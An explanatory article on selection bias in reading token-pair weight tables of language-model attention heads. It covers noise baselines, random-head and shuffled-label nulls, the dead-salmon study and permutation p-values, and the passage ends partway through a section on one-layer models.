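# Selection bias when reading token-by-token weight tables in language models

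## How an attention head becomes a table of token pairs

Selection bias is the error of judging a whole from examples that someone chose because they were striking. It can arise in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain language models by studying their internal components. Researchers can multiply out one small component, an attention head, into a table with a number for every pair of tokens (words or word fragments) in the model's vocabulary. They look for the largest numbers and name the head after the pattern they see, such as copying names or mapping countries to capitals. The table often holds billions of numbers, but the name may be based on a few dozen. How far to trust the name depends partly on what the table contains and omits, which follows from how the model works.

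### The parts of the model

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can process. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have used as a standard test model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which retrains the same design from random weights, lists the other dimensions as 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, and 768 numbers to represent the text at each position.

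Those 768 numbers start as the token's embedding, a list the model looks up. GPT-2 adds a second list for the token's position in the text. This begins the residual stream, a running total at each position. Each layer reads the total and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the total into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding 1 to one token's logit while leaving another's unchanged therefore multiplies the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's by about 2.7.

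Within a layer, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, while attention heads carry information between positions. A head assigns weights that sum to one across the current and earlier positions, then adds a weighted sum of transformed information from them to the stream at the current position. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes each head in GPT-2 small by a QK matrix, which determines which tokens attend to which, and an OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token.

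### Multiplying out the weights

The stream at the attended position is a row x of 768 numbers. The head multiplies x by a value matrix W_V, which reduces it to 64 numbers, and then by an output matrix W_O, which expands it back to 768. There is no nonlinear step between these multiplications, so the two matrices combine into a single OV matrix, W_OV = W_V W_O. If the head gives all its attention to that position, it writes x W_OV.

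Now suppose that x holds nothing except the embedding of one token, which is one row of the embedding matrix E. Multiply what the head writes by the unembedding matrix U, and the result is a list of 50,257 numbers: the amount that the head adds directly to the logit of each possible next token. Doing this for every token in the vocabulary at once gives the table

M = E W_OV U.

The table's rows are attended tokens and its columns are output tokens. GPT-2 uses the same weights for the embedding E and the unembedding U, so U = Eᵀ.

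The QK table comes about in a similar way. To decide how much the current position should attend to an earlier one, the head multiplies the current stream by a query matrix W_Q and the earlier stream by a key matrix W_K, then takes the dot product of the two results. With W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ, and with embeddings again standing in for the streams, the scores for all pairs of tokens are

E W_QK Eᵀ.

In this table, each row is an attending token and each column is a token it might attend to. The head divides the scores by 8 (the square root of 64) and applies softmax across the positions in the text to get its shares of attention.

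Both tables come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The layout of M above matches that of *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024), but many papers print the transpose. *A Mathematical Framework* and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) both put the unembedding on the left, so a column of the OV table in those papers is a row of M.

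A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show how to read one. The numbers in this OV table are invented:

| Attended token | France | Paris | Japan | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Paris | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Japan | −2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Tokyo | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, when the head attends fully to "France", it adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and 1 to that of "Tokyo", leaves that of "France" unchanged, and subtracts 2 from that of "Japan". The logit of "Paris" rises by 2 relative to that of "Tokyo", which multiplies the odds of "Paris" over "Tokyo" by about 7.4. If only half of the head's attention goes to "France", that token's contribution halves. Only differences within the row affect the probabilities, since a row of four 3s would leave them all unchanged.

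The rows of this table are also not independent, because each one is a mixture of the same two patterns. The pattern (−1, 2, −1, 2) raises capitals and lowers countries, and the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) raises French words and lowers Japanese ones. The France row is their sum, the Japan row is the first minus the second, and the other two rows use only the second. No mixture of the two can raise a single token, such as "Paris", and leave the other three unchanged.

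Real tables have the same structure but are much larger. With 50,257 tokens, M has about 2.5 billion entries, and reading one per second without a break would take 80 years. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with one such OV table and one QK table. Newer models have larger vocabularies. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 196,608 tokens, or 38.7 billion entries per table. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) gives 248,320 tokens for Qwen3.5-4B, a fairly small model, or 61.7 billion entries per table.

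The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns that combine to form its rows. It cannot exceed the head dimension, which is 64 in GPT-2 small and 128 in Solar Open 2. In GPT-2 small, each entry of M is the dot product of 64 numbers for the row token and 64 for the column token, so about 6.4 million numbers determine all 2.5 billion entries. Tokens with similar embeddings have similar rows, and a vocabulary typically contains several variants of one word (with and without a capital, with and without a leading space). Ten pairs that fit a pattern may therefore be closer to one independent observation than to ten.

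### What the table leaves out

The formulas above leave out several things that a running model does. The biases, constants that the model adds at various steps, are probably the least worrying omission. Elhage and colleagues note that one can always fold them into the weights by adding a dimension that is permanently 1, but many analysts drop them. McDougall and colleagues found that restoring the query and key biases hardly changed their results for the head they studied. Elhelo and Geva drop the biases on the OV side and acknowledge that these may influence their estimates.

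Layer normalization takes more care. Before a head reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, GPT-2 subtracts the average of the 768 numbers, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. An analyst can merge everything except the division into the neighbouring weights, because those steps are fixed. The division depends on everything else in the stream at that moment, so the 3 in the France row would be 3 logits times a factor that varies with the text. The factor is positive and applies to the whole row, so it doesn't change the order of the tokens within a row, provided that the analyst has merged the fixed part. Comparing the size of entries in different rows is riskier. Wang and colleagues tried to account for the final normalization when they measured what certain heads write, and got correlations similar to those without it, which is mildly reassuring. A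 model trained without normalization, like the one in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), avoids the problem. Its matrix products are exact, though even an exact entry can be large and never matter on real text.

M also leaves out everything the earlier layers do, which is a more serious omission. The derivation assumed that the stream at the attended position holds a single token's embedding. This is nearly true for a head in the first layer, but by the eleventh, ten layers of heads have mixed in information from other tokens and ten MLPs have transformed the result. M has the same row for "bank" whether the word means a riverbank or a lender, while the stream in a real sentence may well differ between the two. M also leaves out the later layers, which can read and change whatever the head wrote. Elhelo and Geva report that their method covers early layers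 poorly and suggest that these layers may not yet work in terms of output tokens.

A high score in the QK table doesn't guarantee that a token gets much attention, because the token competes with the others in the text and one of them may score higher. Softmax also cancels anything that raises every score in a row equally. As Elhage and colleagues note, entries in different rows therefore have no common scale, and it isn't obvious how to give them one.

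### Passing the embeddings through the first MLP

There is a common fix for part of the missing computation. GPT-2 uses the same matrix E to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, and these uses conflict. If the model sent embeddings straight to the unembedding, the table of next-token scores would be E Eᵀ, which is symmetric, so "Barack" could raise the score of "Obama" only as much as "Obama" raised the score of "Barack". The model needs to distinguish input tokens from the tokens it predicts, and the first-layer MLP seems to do this.

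McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 3,000 documents and subtracted the original embedding from the stream just after the first MLP had added its output. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers apparently rely on the first MLP's version of the token and don't need the original.

The fix is to replace E with the output of the first MLP, which gives the table MLP₀(E) W_OV U. This table still has one row per token, because the analyst turns off attention to other tokens when computing it, and its rank is still at most 64. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) use this version in *Successor Heads*, as do McDougall and colleagues. Wang and colleagues did something similar a year earlier, but they took the whole residual stream after the first MLP and also applied the final normalization. Elhelo and Geva mention these variants but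 keep the plain embeddings. The literature can therefore contain two or three different tables for the same head, and a pair that stands out in one may not stand out in another.

The repair helps, but the repaired table still isn't a record of what a head does on real text. McDougall and colleagues tested this for the attended side of the QK table. They took the 5% of predictions where their head, in the eleventh layer, was most useful, and looked at the two tokens it attended to most. When they kept only the part of each token's residual stream that lies along the repaired embedding, the head's attention to these tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. They then tried replacing each token's stream with the one produced by running the model up to that layer while letting each token attend only to itself and the start of the text. The median fall was then 0.06. The repaired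 embedding therefore left out much of what drew the head's attention, and even the second version left out some of it.

### What a short list of pairs can support

These approximations matter more because people can't read the tables in full. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, observe that it is impractical to read even one sorted list of 50,000 tokens, and a table has 50,000 such lists. So analysts keep the top-k, the k highest-scoring entries of a row or of the whole table. An analyst scans a few dozen of these, notices a theme, names the head's function and prints the pairs that fit. The pairs are real, but a reader of the paper can't see how many others the analyst passed over or how hard the analyst had to look.

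In the four-token table, the two largest entries are France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. An analyst who printed only those two would call this a capitals head. That label could mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the head promotes the capitals of at least some countries. A few pairs can support this if a search of the same size through a meaningless table would not have produced equally good pairs, and if the entries have an effect when the model runs.

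A stronger claim is that the head does this for most tokens. Testing it requires knowing how many tokens the claim covers, as well as how many fit. In the invented table, the head promotes the capital for both countries, but these are only two of the four tokens. The fraction is therefore two out of two if the claim is about countries, and two out of four if it is about the vocabulary. A short list of successes gives neither fraction. Checking every row is tedious but simple in principle, since a computer can do it.

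The strongest claim is that the pattern in the table is the head's main job. McDougall and colleagues make such a claim when they write that their head has "one main role across the entire training distribution". Even a complete count over the table can't establish this, because the table gives one row each to "the" and to a rare word fragment, although "the" appears far more often in real text. Showing that takes measurements on text, usually by ablation, which means removing a component and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Someone looking for one job can easily miss others. Gould and colleagues studied a head in the model Pythia-1.4B that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". On ordinary text, they found that it also helped to complete acronyms and sometimes copied earlier tokens.

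The strongest claim also does not follow from the one before it. Suppose the invented head did promote the capital for every country in a much larger vocabulary. If the text mentioned capitals ten times as often as countries, and the head attended equally to each mention, it would still mostly do what the Paris and Tokyo rows describe, which is raise words from the same country. Its largest entries would accurately describe only the less common behavior, promoting capitals.

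## What a search through a table of pure noise finds

To judge a short list of pairs, an analyst needs to know what the same search would find in a meaningless table. The simplest such table is the same size as one of GPT-2 small's and has an independent random number in each of its 2.5 billion cells. Here the numbers come from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The entries have nothing to do with the tokens on their rows and columns, so any pattern the analyst finds comes from the search.

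### The largest of 2.5 billion random numbers

About one draw in 3.5 million exceeds 5, so 2.5 billion draws should produce about 720 values that pass a threshold of 5. About 80,000 should exceed 4, and two or three should exceed 6. The top 50 entries would all lie above roughly 5.5.

There is a formula for the largest entry. For n independent draws, Zapata (2025), in *Sharp large deviation estimates for Gaussian extrema*, gives the standard constants

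a = √(2 ln n) and b = a − ln(a√(2π)) / a.

The largest draw is approximately b plus a random fluctuation that averages 0.577/a. *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) derives an equivalent expression for the average. With n = 50,257², ln n is 21.65, so a is 6.58 and b is 6.15. The largest entry should therefore average 6.24, and in 98% of such tables it should fall between 5.9 and 6.9.

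The expected maximum depends little on the size of the table. A vocabulary of 248,320 tokens gives 24 times as many entries as GPT-2 small's but raises the expected maximum only to 6.7. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, an analyst can divide 5% by the number of entries (the Bonferroni correction), which puts the threshold for GPT-2 small at 6.6. An entry of 8 would be decisive evidence against noise, since Zapata's upper bound puts the chance of noise producing one below two in a million. A few large entries can therefore show that a trained table differs from independent noise, but this proves little about the head's function.

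### Pairs that look related by chance

Analysts report entries that are large and also make sense, so the calculation also needs the chance that an entry in a noise table happens to pair related words. Suppose a reader would see 0.1% of all token pairs as related, for example because they are synonyms, spellings of one word, or words on the same topic. This rate is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since it gives each token about 50 related tokens in the whole vocabulary.

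GPT-2 medium has 384 heads. An analyst who read the top 50 pairs in each of 384 random tables, one per head, would read 19,200 pairs, and about 19 of them would look related. If the analyst reported only those 19, readers could mistake them for discoveries.

However, they would be scattered, with one related pair in each of about 19 heads. The chance that any head had three is under 1%. A complete top-50 list in which most pairs share a theme is therefore much better evidence than the same number of pairs gathered from many heads. The conclusion depends on how readily the reader calls a pair related. If 1% of pairs looked related, the search would find 192, and about five heads would have three or more.

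### Where the choices enter

Choosing which rows to show may bias the results more than taking the largest entries does. Suppose an analyst lists the ten highest-scoring outputs for every token in one random table. At the 0.1% rate, about 500 of the 50,257 rows would have at least one related token in their top ten. If the analyst printed only twenty of those rows, every one would look like a success, even though the head does nothing.

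Searching across heads raises the largest entry expected from noise. That entry averages 7.1 across 384 independent tables, compared with 6.2 for one table, so a head picked for its largest entry should be compared with the largest entry across 384 random heads. The same bias arises when someone looks at every layer and then reports that a pattern appears "in layer 19". *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, guards against this by never choosing a layer for a main result after seeing the scores. It reports the best layers only in analyses labelled as descriptive.

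The wording of the function is the easiest choice to overlook. Suppose that 1% of a vocabulary is place names. Both tokens are place names in one pair out of 10,000, so a random top-50 list would contain 0.005 such pairs on average. At least one token is a place name in about 2% of pairs, so the same list would contain about one of these on average. An analyst who starts with "maps places to places" and settles for "concerns places" makes each pair about 200 times more likely to fit by chance, and readers of the published label can't tell that it was originally narrower.

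Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tested whether the sign of one number in a model's residual stream could separate 50 tokens for a concept, such as animals, from the rest of the vocabulary. A number unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5. Because they reported the best score among several thousand numbers, they reran the search on 100 random sets of 50 tokens to measure how high the best score would be by chance. The 95th percentile of these best scores was between 0.63 and 0.65 in the four models. The extreme-value formula predicts about 0.65 for 2,560 independent numbers. Real concepts averaged 0.85 to 0.88, well above chance, but a reader who compared them with 0.5 instead of the 95th percentile would overstate the margin by half or more.

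### Why real tables are not independent noise

A trained head's table has only 64 independent patterns, and this alone changes what a search finds. Imagine a random head in which every token gets 64 independent normal numbers as a row and another 64 as a column. Each entry is the dot product of two such lists, divided by 8 so that the standard deviation is again 1. These are the average numbers of large entries in a table for GPT-2 small's vocabulary:

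| Entries above | Independent noise | Random head of rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80,000 | 157,000 |
| 5 | 720 | 3,500 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 49 |

The random head has about twenty times as many entries above 6. By chance, some tokens get a 64-number vector with greater length than usual, which scales up all their entries in proportion. The large entries therefore cluster in those tokens' rows and columns.

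Real embeddings make the bunching worse, because vocabularies contain many near-copies. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) counted tokens that differ only in a space, a capital letter or a plural ending. These near-duplicates made up 35% of the vocabulary of Llama 1 and 2, 43% of GPT-4's and 46% of Claude 2.1's. The researchers trained small models on a vocabulary in which every token had an artificial duplicate. Each pair started with unrelated random embeddings, but after training their cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Natural variants such as "now" and "Now" may be less alike. Models got worse when the researchers merged such variants, so the differences between them evidently carry some information.

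A random head mostly preserves these similarities. If two embeddings have a cosine of 0.8, projecting them from 768 dimensions to 64 with a random matrix typically changes that cosine by only about 0.05. Suppose the head happens to give "Paris" a score of 5 in the row for "spoon". A variant of "Paris" with a cosine of 0.8 to it should then score about 4, give or take 0.6, and only one or two unrelated tokens in the row would score that high. The top tokens in the row might be "Paris", " Paris", "paris" and "Parisian". An analyst might well call this a Paris head because the list is coherent, but its random weights encode no connection between spoons and Paris.

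The same thing happens on the input side, where "spoon", " spoon" and "spoons" will have similar rows. One chance match can therefore appear as nine pairs, because three forms of the input each pair with three forms of the output. Chance pairs are then no longer scattered across heads. If the 19 related pairs expected from 384 random heads came in groups of nine, they would be in about two heads, and each would seem to have a theme.

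Differences in embedding length have a cruder effect. Because every entry is a dot product, a token whose vector is 1.5 times the usual length multiplies its whole column by 1.5. An ordinary column of noise has about one chance in 70 of containing an entry above 5, while the stretched column would contain about 22 such entries. The same output token then ranks first in many rows. A list from Dar and colleagues has this kind of repetition. They label one head in GPT-2 medium "British Spelling", and its first fourteen pairs all match a word, such as "realise", "organise" or "civilisation", with " Whilst". A long vector for " Whilst" is one possible cause, though the list can't establish it. Either way, the fourteen pairs show the head responding to several British spellings but producing only one output.

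### Choosing what to compare with

A random baseline repeats the analysis on scrambled data. How much this proves depends on how much of the real table the scrambling preserves.

Independent random entries are the weakest comparison, and the arithmetic above means there is no need to generate any. If a result is no better than this noise, the size of the table and the reader's readiness to accept a pattern as meaningful are enough to explain it. A result that beats noise may still be due entirely to low rank, spelling variants or a few long vectors.

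A random head is a harder baseline to beat than pure noise. The analyst keeps the real embeddings and unembeddings but replaces the matrix between them, W_OV, with the product of a random 768-by-64 matrix and a random 64-by-768 one. The table E W_OV U then has the right rank, near-duplicates and vector lengths. A researcher who scores trained heads against lists of word pairs can score random matrices against the same lists. Any score above the random level must come from the trained head's own weights.

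The random head still uses its 64 directions about equally, whereas a trained head may rely mainly on a few, which would make its rows more repetitive. An analyst can allow for this by keeping the strength of each direction (the singular values of W_OV) and randomizing only where the directions point. Copying is a bigger problem, because a head that writes back part of what it reads will raise the tokens whose embeddings resemble the input. Nalagatla and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of "France" include "Paris", "Rome", "Spain" and "Germany". A head could therefore score higher than every random head at producing capitals by copying loosely, even if the link between countries and capitals came entirely from the embeddings. Comparing the head's table with E Eᵀ, the table for plain copying, would reveal this.

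Nalagatla and colleagues repeated their search on untrained models, whose weights are all random. The best single number averaged 0.61 for Qwen 3.5-4B, 0.60 for Gemma 3-4B and 0.68 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.80, 0.76 and 0.84 after training. They attribute the excess over 0.5 to similarity between input embeddings "that passes through random projections". That may be part of it, but random sets of tokens scored about as high in the trained models as the best numbers did in untrained Qwen and Gemma. Picking the best of thousands of numbers would therefore probably produce the Qwen and Gemma figures on its own, and only the Mistral figure seems to need a further explanation.

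The third kind of baseline keeps every number in the trained table in place but shuffles the token labels, so the column for "Paris" might now be labelled "seventeen". The shuffled table has the same rank, column norms and clumps of large entries as the real one. If it yields equally good pairs, the original list is not evidence that the table links related words.

However, shuffling tokens one at a time separates "Paris" from "paris", so the shuffled lists look like gibberish. The real table can then look better merely because its spelling variants stayed together, which makes this test in one respect easier to pass than a comparison with a random head. Shuffling whole clusters fixes this by swapping all the variants of "Paris" with all the variants of some other word. The output lists stay coherent, and only the connection between input and output is lost. This is the strictest of these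 tests because a label like "maps countries to capitals" is a claim about that connection.

Shuffling token labels by cluster requires some judgement. If the clusters are too narrow, the shuffle separates related tokens, such as "Paris" and "Parisian", and if they are too broad, there are few groups to swap. Swapping a common word with a rare fragment also moves labels between long and short columns, so it is safer to swap clusters whose vectors have similar lengths. Even a perfect shuffle tests only the table, not what the head does on real text.

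Trying more than one kind of shuffle can help check whether a result depends on that choice. *Perturbation* (2026) did this when testing whether seven untrained copies of the language model RoBERTa-large shared a pattern of columns in their transfer matrices. These are tables of how much an effect carries over from one item to another. The test took a 33-by-33 block from each matrix, averaged the correlation over all 21 pairs of copies, and compared that average with the averages from 10,000 shuffles of the columns. The shuffled matrices had a higher average than the real ones 72% of the time. Shuffling every entry instead, for another 10,000 trials, gave 72.5%, so neither method showed any sign of a shared pattern.

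### The dead salmon

The best-known warning about searching too many numbers comes from neuroscience. For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods.

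A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so at the threshold the researchers used, a probability of 0.001 per voxel, chance alone should produce around 130 positives. They found one cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. After they corrected for the number of tests with two standard methods, no active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%. All the major software packages already offered such corrections, but only 74% of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* had used one. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

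Many researchers had tried to avoid false positives by ignoring isolated voxels and accepting only clusters. But neighbouring voxels have similar signals, partly because the software smooths the image, so chance positives also come in clusters. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum cluster of ten voxels still produced "significant" clusters in pure noise almost every time. Token tables have the same problem because spelling variants of a word tend to have similar weights, so requiring several similar outputs before naming a head doesn't rule out chance.

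Bennett and colleagues also separate multiple comparisons from another error, which they call non-independence. If a researcher selects voxels because they correlate strongly with something, and then reports the strength of that correlation in the same voxels, the figure will be too high even when the effect is real, because selection favours voxels whose noise happened to raise the correlation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds the same effect when it scores descriptions of when individual weights are active. Descriptions that scored well by luck on one set of text fell back towards the chance level on new text, and the drop was larger for ordinary dense models than for models trained to have few nonzero weights.

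A token-pair table is fixed, so an analyst can't draw a second sample of it, but could split the vocabulary in half. The analyst could look for patterns in one half of the rows, write down a label, and count how often it holds in the other half. All the spellings of a word would have to go into the same half, or the second half would partly repeat the first.

### Random networks with plausible explanations

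Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the study of neural networks has the same problem in a worse form. They collect cases in which popular methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. One of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into supposedly meaningful features.

Their own example uses BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They randomized all its weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged its internal numbers over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal numbers, also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it wasn't trained on.

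The salmon's brain activity was a fluke, and a second scan would probably have put it somewhere else. A random BERT, by contrast, does contain information about sentiment, because it turns different words into different numbers and a probe can learn which numbers go with "awful". More data would only strengthen the result. The mistake would be to credit the result to something the model had learned. Testing against random guessing can't reveal that mistake, however carefully the researcher corrects for the number of tests.

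Méloux and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with null models, which keep its architecture but lack the computation in question. To make one, they suggest randomizing all the weights or only one block, rotating the internal representations at random, using a partly trained copy, or shuffling the labels. They note that different nulls test different things, and they ask researchers to report which one they used. The researcher also chooses a test statistic, a number for how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe. Most importantly, the researcher must run the same method from start to finish on every null model and compute the same statistic each time.

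They tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomized models for each. For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized models. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task, which is the closest to a random head between real embeddings, tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from how Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and they still explained about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the gap was clear by the end of the model. Someone who compared the trained model with random guessing would have credited its layers with much geographic information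 that was already in the embeddings.

Comparing a layer with such a baseline measures what training added, so a layer that fails to beat it may still contain the information tested for. Méloux and colleagues point out that the other layers of BERT do contain information about parts of speech, since much of it comes in with the tokens and survives random processing.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* describes its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with them shows whether training helps beyond what the architecture and tokenizer provide, which is useful to know, but it doesn't give a probability.

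### From a baseline to a p-value

To get a probability, the analyst needs many randomized versions. Suppose that B of them give a statistic each, and that b of those are at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the ones are added. If the real result comes from the same distribution as the random results, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 results. The chance that it comes first is therefore 1/(B + 1), and the p-value can't be smaller than that.

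In an invented example, an analyst searches the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium for one that maps countries to capitals, and 6 of the top 50 pairs fit in the best head. The analyst then shuffles the token labels by cluster 199 times, searching all 384 heads again after each shuffle and recording the highest count. If 3 of the 199 shuffles give 6 or more, p = (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. If none do, p = 0.005.

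The analyst has to repeat the whole search after each shuffle, because this head was chosen for scoring highest of the 384. Shuffling only that head would be a suitable test if it had been chosen in advance. Taking the best of 384 each time applies the same selection to the shuffled data, so no further correction for the number of heads is necessary. If the analyst also tried twenty relations before settling on capitals, each repeat has to include all twenty, scored on a common scale.

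Testing every row separately takes far more shuffles. Phipson and Smyth consider testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. If researchers calculate p-values as b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1), about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even when no gene has any effect. No correction can remove these false discoveries, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. For the 50,257 rows of a GPT-2 table, the same mistake would give about 50 false discoveries. The correct formula never gives zero, but a row would need a p-value below about one in a million to survive the Bonferroni correction, which would take about a million shuffles. A single statistic for the whole search needs far fewer. Méloux and colleagues note that even B = 20 allows a p-value as low as 0.048, and B = 100 allows 0.0099.

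The p-value formula assumes that, if the head had no function, the real arrangement of labels would be just another shuffle. Shuffling tokens one at a time breaks this assumption because it scatters the spellings of "Paris" across the vocabulary, which no trained model would do. The p-value then comes out too small. A small p-value also doesn't mean a large effect. Trained heads differ from random ones in many ways, and with enough shuffles almost any of these differences could produce a small p-value.

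Méloux and colleagues call beating a randomized network "a very low bar". They argue that the salmon was an easy case because correcting for multiple comparisons fixed it. The harder problem is that several explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output is still right when one node is removed, so an analyst who tests only by removal could say that the network works through the first node, the second, or both. No amount of data of that kind would decide between these explanations. The analyst can decide by setting each node to 1 in turn while the input is 0, because the output changes both times and only the explanation with both nodes predicts this.

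The label on a head can be ambiguous in the same way. France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo fit both "maps countries to capitals" and "maps countries to their largest cities", so both readings would get the same p-value from those pairs. The row for Turkey would help distinguish them, because a capitals head should raise "Ankara" above "Istanbul".

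## Curated examples and the first summary statistics in one-layer models

Elhage and colleagues first read token-pair tables in models simple enough for the tables to be almost exact. Their one-layer models had attention heads but no MLPs, typically with 12 heads of dimension 64 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. No earlier layer had changed the stream these heads read, and the models added position information only to the queries and keys, which kept it out of the stream. Each token's row in the OV table is therefore exactly what a head adds to the logits when it attends fully to that token, apart from the scaling in the final normalization.

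### Reading the model as skip-trigrams

In a one-layer model, the logits for the next token are a plain sum:

logits = D(c) + Σ a_h(i) M_h(t_i).

Here c is the current token, and D(c) is its row in the table E U, which links embeddings directly to outputs. The sum runs over every head h and every position i up to the current one. The number a_h(i) is the share of attention that head h gives to position i, and M_h(t_i) is the row of that head's OV table for t_i, the token at that position. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can represent little more than which tokens tend to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

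Each term in the sum involves three tokens. The source is the earlier token that the head attends to, the destination is the current token, and the out token is the one whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram. One of their examples is "Israel … K → nes". If "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", the head raises the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

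A vocabulary of GPT-2's size allows about 127 trillion skip-trigrams per head. The head's QK and OV tables together assign a number to each, and an analyst can look up any of these numbers without running the model. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to "a giant pile of cards", since each card is readable but no one could hold them all in mind.

Even in these models, a skip-trigram doesn't have a fixed effect, because a head's attention weights must sum to one. Suppose "Israel" gets a QK score of 5, twenty other tokens get 0, and the OV entry for "nes" is 3. "Israel" then receives 88% of the attention, and the head adds 2.6 to the logit of "nes". If the text also contains one token with a score of 9, the share for "Israel" falls to 2% and the contribution to 0.05. If that token's OV row is all zeros, the head has almost no effect on any logit, and a list of large OV entries would not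 show this. Elhage and colleagues mention the dependence on other tokens in a footnote. They also warn that a head may have a zero entry because another head already has the same effect, and that a few heads attend mainly by position, which the token-pair QK table omits.

### How the authors chose their examples

Elhage and colleagues found their examples by searching for large entries, and call the result "a curated tour". Most of the examples show copying, in which a head raises the logit of an earlier token where that token could plausibly come next. For example, after "lambda" has appeared, a head raises the logit of "lambda" when the current text is a dollar sign and a backslash, which is how the symbol begins in the typesetting language LaTeX. Another example shows the same behavior for "nbsp", a code for a space in web pages.

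An analyst who counts only exact matches between source and output tokens would miss some copying. For example, a tokenizer may have a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says that it chose the source token in each copying example because the token showed interesting behaviour. It then lists the highest-scoring destinations and outputs for that token, with an ellipsis wherever it skipped an entry. It also links to listings of the largest entries in several models, which it describes as not cherry-picked. It describes the more varied examples, such as the Knesset, only as striking ones found among the largest entries.

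This is much better than printing a few pairs without comment. Within a row, the reader knows that no one skipped 300 meaningless outputs to reach a good one. Sceptics can also use the linked listings to do their own count.

However, the rule doesn't restrict which rows are chosen, and even a table of pure noise can contain hundreds of good-looking rows. An ellipsis shows that something is missing but not how much. The linked listings aren't hand-picked, but their entries are still selected by size, which favours tokens with long vectors and tokens with many spelling variants. A random sample of rows would have shown what a typical row looks like. The paper also doesn't report how many of the listed entries made sense to its authors.

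The lists of destinations are even less reliable, because ranking destinations for a fixed source means comparing QK scores from different rows, which have no common scale. A destination could top the list just because its scores are high for every source.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests typing obscure skip-trigrams into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions. This is a sensible way to discover what "K" and "nes" have to do with Israel, but a search engine can find a connection between many things, so meaningless triples will also seem to make sense more often. As a control, an analyst could type in random triples and measure how often they seem to make sense.

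Copying is less exposed to these problems because the analyst can define a match before looking, without having to judge whether two words are related. In a table of independent noise, a token has one chance in 50,257 of being the top output in its own row, so on average one row in the table would show this. About ten rows would have their own token somewhere in the top ten. If a large share of rows showed copying, chance would not explain it.

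### Pairs that a list of successes would hide

Elhage and colleagues also published failures, which they call skip-trigram "bugs". If a single head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

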